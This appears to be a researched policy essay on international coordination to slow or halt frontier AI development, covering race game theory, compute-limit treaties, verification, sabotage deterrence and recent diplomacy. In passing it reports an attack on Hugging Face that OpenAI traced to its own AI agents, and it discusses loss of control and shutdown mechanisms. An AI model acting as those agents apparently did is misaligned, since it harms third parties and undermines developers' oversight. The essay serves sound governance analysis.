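The teams in that model can't make a deal. A simpler game, with invented figures, shows what a deal would have to change. Two developers each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The winner gets 10, the loser gets 4, and both get 0 if there is a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, developers who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a lone rusher wins 90 per cent of the time. Rushing alone carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the rusher's expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4), or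 7.52.

| | Both careful | One rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Payoffs if the loser gets 4 | 6.65 each | Rusher 7.52, careful developer 3.68 | 4.9 each |
| Payoffs if the loser gets 8 | 8.55 each | Rusher 7.84, careful developer 6.56 | 6.3 each |

When the loser gets 4, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. So both rush and get 4.9 each, although each would have got 6.65 if both had been careful. When the loser gets 8, each does better by being careful, whatever the other does. A credible promise to share the technology or the profits could therefore stop the race without any rule against rushing.

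If the loser's payoff is between about 6.2 and 7.3, a developer does better by being careful only if it expects the other to be careful. Reliable verification might then be enough by itself. Below that range, an agreement also needs penalties. With the loser's payoff at 4, a developer that expects its rival to comply gains 0.87 by cheating, so a penalty of 2 deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 44 per cent. Evidence of danger also helps. If both developers believed that the risk from just one of them rushing was above 29 per cent, neither would rush while the other was careful.

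Governments that expect the winner to dominate the world will put the loser's payoff well below 4, which makes rushing even more attractive. Much of the diplomacy over AI concerns how low the loser's payoff would be.

### Agreeing on a slower pace

The mildest proposals would slow development without stopping it. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every six months, a rate that multiplies it by 64 in three years. If developers agreed to double it only once a year, it would grow eightfold over the same period, and evaluators would have more time with each generation of models.

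*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. The other two steps need rivals to agree. In the United States, competitors who agree to delay their products also risk breaking antitrust law unless the government protects them.

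Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and their governments have the security, rules and risk management to slow down sharply later. Bostrom's plan was to move quickly and pause just short of superintelligence. Christiano's approach seems safer, because a company that has never slowed down under pressure is unlikely to start when the stakes are highest.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants a more selective halt. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he calls on every country to stop the development of the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, and to shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Countries with no frontier developer of their own could threaten to exclude companies in this way. This threat would work best if large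 markets acted together, since a company could do without a small one.

### A ban until conditions are met

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a much stricter bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had working rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need approval before deploying an advanced system. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. According to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would also immediately halt AI that can develop new AI in place of people.

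The pause would end when the department had rules and a process for reviewing models, even if no one knew how to control more capable systems. The definition of superintelligence is also inconsistent. The sponsors' one-page summary includes any system that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale qualify. The announcement sets a higher bar, describing a system that exceeds people across most domains. Because companies would face dissolution, the courts would have to decide quickly which definition applies.

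Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but its chances are poor. It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it. An American ban wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but the bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, alliances and export controls.

### A treaty with compute limits

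*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how a worldwide halt could work, based on a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in 2025. States would prohibit training above a compute limit and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient or lets developers spread training over many small sites. Each state would check that the others were complying.

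The draft sets the limit at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and calls for monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the limit.

That margin would disappear without the restrictions on research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, in three years those 16 chips could train the equivalent of today's 10^24-operation model in about ten weeks. At sixteenfold a year, they would need less than 11 hours. Restricting research is the least familiar part of the treaty and probably the hardest to enforce, but a compute limit meant to last for years depends on it.

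People could keep using existing models, which would make the halt much cheaper. Barnett allows this because he doesn't consider those models catastrophically dangerous. But he counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help build a dangerous successor, and Anthropic already uses its models to do a growing share of its research. If regulators decided that such models were too dangerous to run freely, they would have to monitor very small clusters, because a model that takes 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

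### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states could restrain each other without a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with a cyberattack that ruined a training run and, if that failed, by attacking the data centre. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To limit escalation, it recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and that they build data centres away from cities.

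This plan is attractive because enemies can follow it without trusting each other. But nuclear retaliation can wait until after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival finishes, so the saboteur must know how close the rival is. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to measure when a system is capable enough to set off catastrophic AI development. That threshold is therefore a poor trigger for attacking a nuclear-armed country, since a false alarm could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

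The threat could also encourage states to bury their data centres or scatter their chips, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Sabotage is useless against a model that the rival has already trained and copied. Barnett accepts military force as a last resort for enforcing a treaty, and expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would use it. They might well do so against a small state, but the United States and China seem much less likely to bomb each other's data centres, however worried their leaders were.

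### How states could check each other

A treaty on training would need several kinds of check, because each has gaps.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power each state has declared | Smuggled chips, secret stockpiles and chips at military sites |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are present and what they are running | Undeclared sites, and work disguised to look harmless |
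| Power and satellite data | Large buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections | Small clusters, and what any site is computing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Intentions, secret projects and false records | Projects with few staff, and states that punish people who talk |

When inspectors count chips, the number missing matters more than the percentage. Suppose the world has ten million chips like the H100 and inspectors account for 99 per cent of them (an invented figure). The other 100,000 could complete 10^26 operations in about a month. Barnett worries that states expecting a treaty might stockpile chips beforehand. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it hadn't stockpiled any, which may mean letting them inspect military data centres.

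Inspectors at a data centre must distinguish forbidden training from permitted work, ideally without seeing anyone's secrets. Devices that could do this are mostly prototypes, and they would have to withstand tampering by a state that owns the data centre. If neither side trusts the devices, inspectors could watch operators disconnect the chips. This would be convincing evidence that the chips were not being used for training, but everyone would lose the use of the models running on them.

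Satellites are good at finding big sites, but 16 H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, as much as three home car chargers. A developer could also split one training run across many small sites. Internet providers might notice the traffic between those sites, though Barnett thinks a skilled adversary could hide it.

Secret projects also need staff, who may expose them. If 200 people work on a project and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, there is an 87 per cent chance that someone will do so that year. Barnett suggests tracking and interviewing leading researchers, who are few enough that a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. But if AI agents did most of the work and the project needed only ten people, the chance of exposure would fall to about 10 per cent a year. Automated research would therefore weaken this check while also making secret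 projects more dangerous.

Governments are not ready to coordinate a slowdown or halt in AI development. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with contributors from Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and several Western institutions, assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker on verification than on setting up institutions. It recommends coordinated verification, so that outsiders can check whether safety commitments are being kept. This recommendation is encouraging because so many of the group's members are Chinese, though the report does not represent any government's position. The report leaves out military AI, where inspections would be hardest to agree on. It also defines frontier AI by ability, without a compute threshold, which makes verification harder because inspectors can count operations much more easily than they can judge abilities.

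### Lessons from nuclear and chemical weapons

Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in 1991 and agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Inspectors had the advantage of counting large objects that few ordinary businesses own, such as missiles and bombers, whereas shops, banks and hospitals use AI chips. Political trust can also fade, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the latest of these treaties.

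A treaty on dangerous AI models has to stop developers from creating them, whereas a nuclear treaty can reduce arsenals that already exist. Inspectors can confirm that a missile is gone by watching someone cut it up, but Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves further copies along the way, and the developer is better placed than any thief to keep one. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

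The chemical industry is a closer comparison, because a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make weapons too. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, states declare their stocks and inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, under international supervision. The convention has been less effective against undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in that country, but no member has ever done so. States might be just as reluctant to demand access to a rival's military data centres.

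Hidden sarin can kill thousands of people, but it can't wipe out humanity, and a treaty can survive its discovery. If one hidden AI model could cause an existential catastrophe, inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded, which is a much higher standard than either kind of treaty has met.

### What states have agreed

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre's institute recounts.

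France then gathered governments and companies for the Paris Call of 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They also agree to share information about serious incidents and publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This commitment is a useful addition after the Hugging Face attack, although it can't cover copies of open-weight models.

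*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

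The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. The signatories agreed on no shared limit on risk, so a developer can keep every promise in the text and still train any system it likes. They also set no penalties and appointed no inspectors. They agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help with reporting incidents across borders. In the two-developer game, the Paris Call may give each side slightly better information about the danger, but it changes neither the penalty for rushing nor the loser's payoff.

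The United States and China, which matter most, are holding their own talks. In September they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected it to meet by November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, set it up so that each side could warn the other of threats. In a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

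The latest step came on 19 November, when Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, the two agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

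Neither account mentions a limit on training or any way to check compliance. The military promise doesn't cover a company that loses control of a civilian model, and "major" and "involvement" can be read in many ways. The governments can use the alert channel to share only what they know. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so the US government could not have warned China much sooner.

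Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could restrain superintelligence, Interfax-Ukraine reported. But Mint, citing Fox News, reported him saying that he and Xi both want regulations. He may see no conflict between national rules and opposition to global ones, but a treaty with inspectors would require him or a successor to accept some international authority. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

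### Keeping the option to stop

Governments that reject a halt today might want one later, and Barnett asks what they need to do now to keep it possible. He works for MIRI, which advocates a halt, but most of the steps he proposes would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or enforce safety rules.

| Step | Why it would help later | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
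| Track existing chips | Inspectors could find them and bring them into monitored sites | Congress is considering a tracking requirement for exported chips |
| Keep chipmaking concentrated | There would be fewer factories to watch | The United States restricts chipmaking tools, but China is building its own supply chain |
| Develop monitoring for chips | Safe uses of AI could continue during a halt | Mostly prototypes |
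| Track AI abilities | Governments would know when to act | Federal testing in the United States is voluntary |
| Build diplomatic trust | Rivals might accept inspections | The US-China dialogue has no inspections |

Barnett wants chips to have location tracking that users can't switch off, and to stop working if their location can't be verified. He also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent computing power instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres.

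Even a small chance of needing these measures could justify them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that governments will want to stop, a 10 per cent chance that early preparation decides whether they can, and that stopping would then cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. Preparation would cut the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points, a reduction worth $646 billion to the United States alone on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. The inputs are guesses, but a benefit one-tenth as large would still justify spending tens of billions of dollars.

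However, these steps do little about the losses that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse, including those caused by algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models. He thinks governments could recover more easily from weak enforcement or a rival's refusal to allow inspections. Tracking chips doesn't slow algorithmic progress, and tracking models' abilities may only reveal that a dangerous model already exists. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. By his reasoning, governments that want to be sure they can still stop development would have to restrain some research before deciding whether to stop.

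His diplomatic proposal also carries a risk, because he suggests that rivals share information about the abilities of their unreleased models, and in the race model that knowledge makes the danger worse. Sharing the locations of data centres and reports of dangerous behaviour would build trust without revealing exactly who is ahead.

### Countries that stay outside

Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Open Chinese models were about four to seven months behind in hacking in mid-2026, so a unilateral American pause much longer than that would probably end the American lead in that field. But a lead in hacking doesn't prevent American laboratories from losing control of their own models.

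An agreement between the United States and China would leave far fewer developers outside it. Both countries could bring in their allies, and the chip supply chain still runs through a handful of companies. Barnett thinks the two countries could manage a few holdouts through economic pressure. A holdout with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to complete 10^26 operations, which allows some time for that pressure to work. After a few years of improvements in algorithms, the holdout might need only weeks to train an equally capable model.

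Barnett warns that agreement will become harder if more countries develop frontier AI or stop aligning with either the United States or China. A war between the two would probably end any chance of agreement.

### Catching up after a pause

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities. If training stopped for two years while everything else continued at recent rates, developers would have 16 times as much computing power for their largest runs and would need only a ninth as much for the same result. Their first models after the pause could effectively use 144 times as much compute as those before it. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level over those two years, but evaluators would have seen the models in between.

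States can avoid much of this jump by raising the limit gradually. If they doubled it every six months and tested the new models at each step, developers would take two years to use all the additional chips. A gradual increase doesn't offset better algorithms, which would make the first permitted run nine times as effective. A long pause therefore needs restrictions on research, or a lower compute limit when training resumes. Investors might build fewer data centres if they couldn't profit from larger models, so the stock of chips would probably grow more slowly than this example assumes.

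Keeping the increases gradual is a harder problem. Each state would know that its rival had a large stock of idle chips and could use them all at once. The last months of a pause might be the most dangerous, because a state that expected the agreement to fail would want to restart before its rival.

### Controls that create new dangers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons out of glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, cities could not survive unless governments could stop almost everybody who tried. He suggests that some future invention may be that dangerous. Civilisation would then need extremely effective policing, and stronger global governance to restrain states. As an extreme example of such policing, he describes a device that everyone would wear, with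 cameras and microphones connected to monitoring stations. He doesn't recommend building it now, and he recognises that a tyrant could use it to stay in power.

Stopping a race between large developers doesn't require anything like this. Clusters above the draft treaty's limit cost roughly half a million dollars, so inspectors would watch companies, universities and government sites. Researchers would lose some privacy and freedom, but households would be largely unaffected.

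Compute controls would fail, in Barnett's example, if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single home graphics card. Governments would then have to monitor private computers or give up on enforcement. If they scanned a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, they would have 100,000 innocent people to investigate. A government that opposes mass surveillance therefore has some reason to support narrow controls early, while dangerous training still requires a building that is easy to spot.

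Even narrow controls risk concentrating power. If a treaty stopped companies but exempted military laboratories, the American and Chinese governments might end up with the world's only frontier AI. To prevent this, the treaty would have to apply the same limits to state projects and let inspectors from rival countries see those projects. Keeping the inspectors separate from whoever imposes penalties would also make abuse harder.

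An expiry date would stop emergency powers from becoming permanent by default, but every party would also know when to have its chips ready. States could reduce that risk by renewing the treaty several years before it expired, so that all parties knew well in advance whether the limits would continue.
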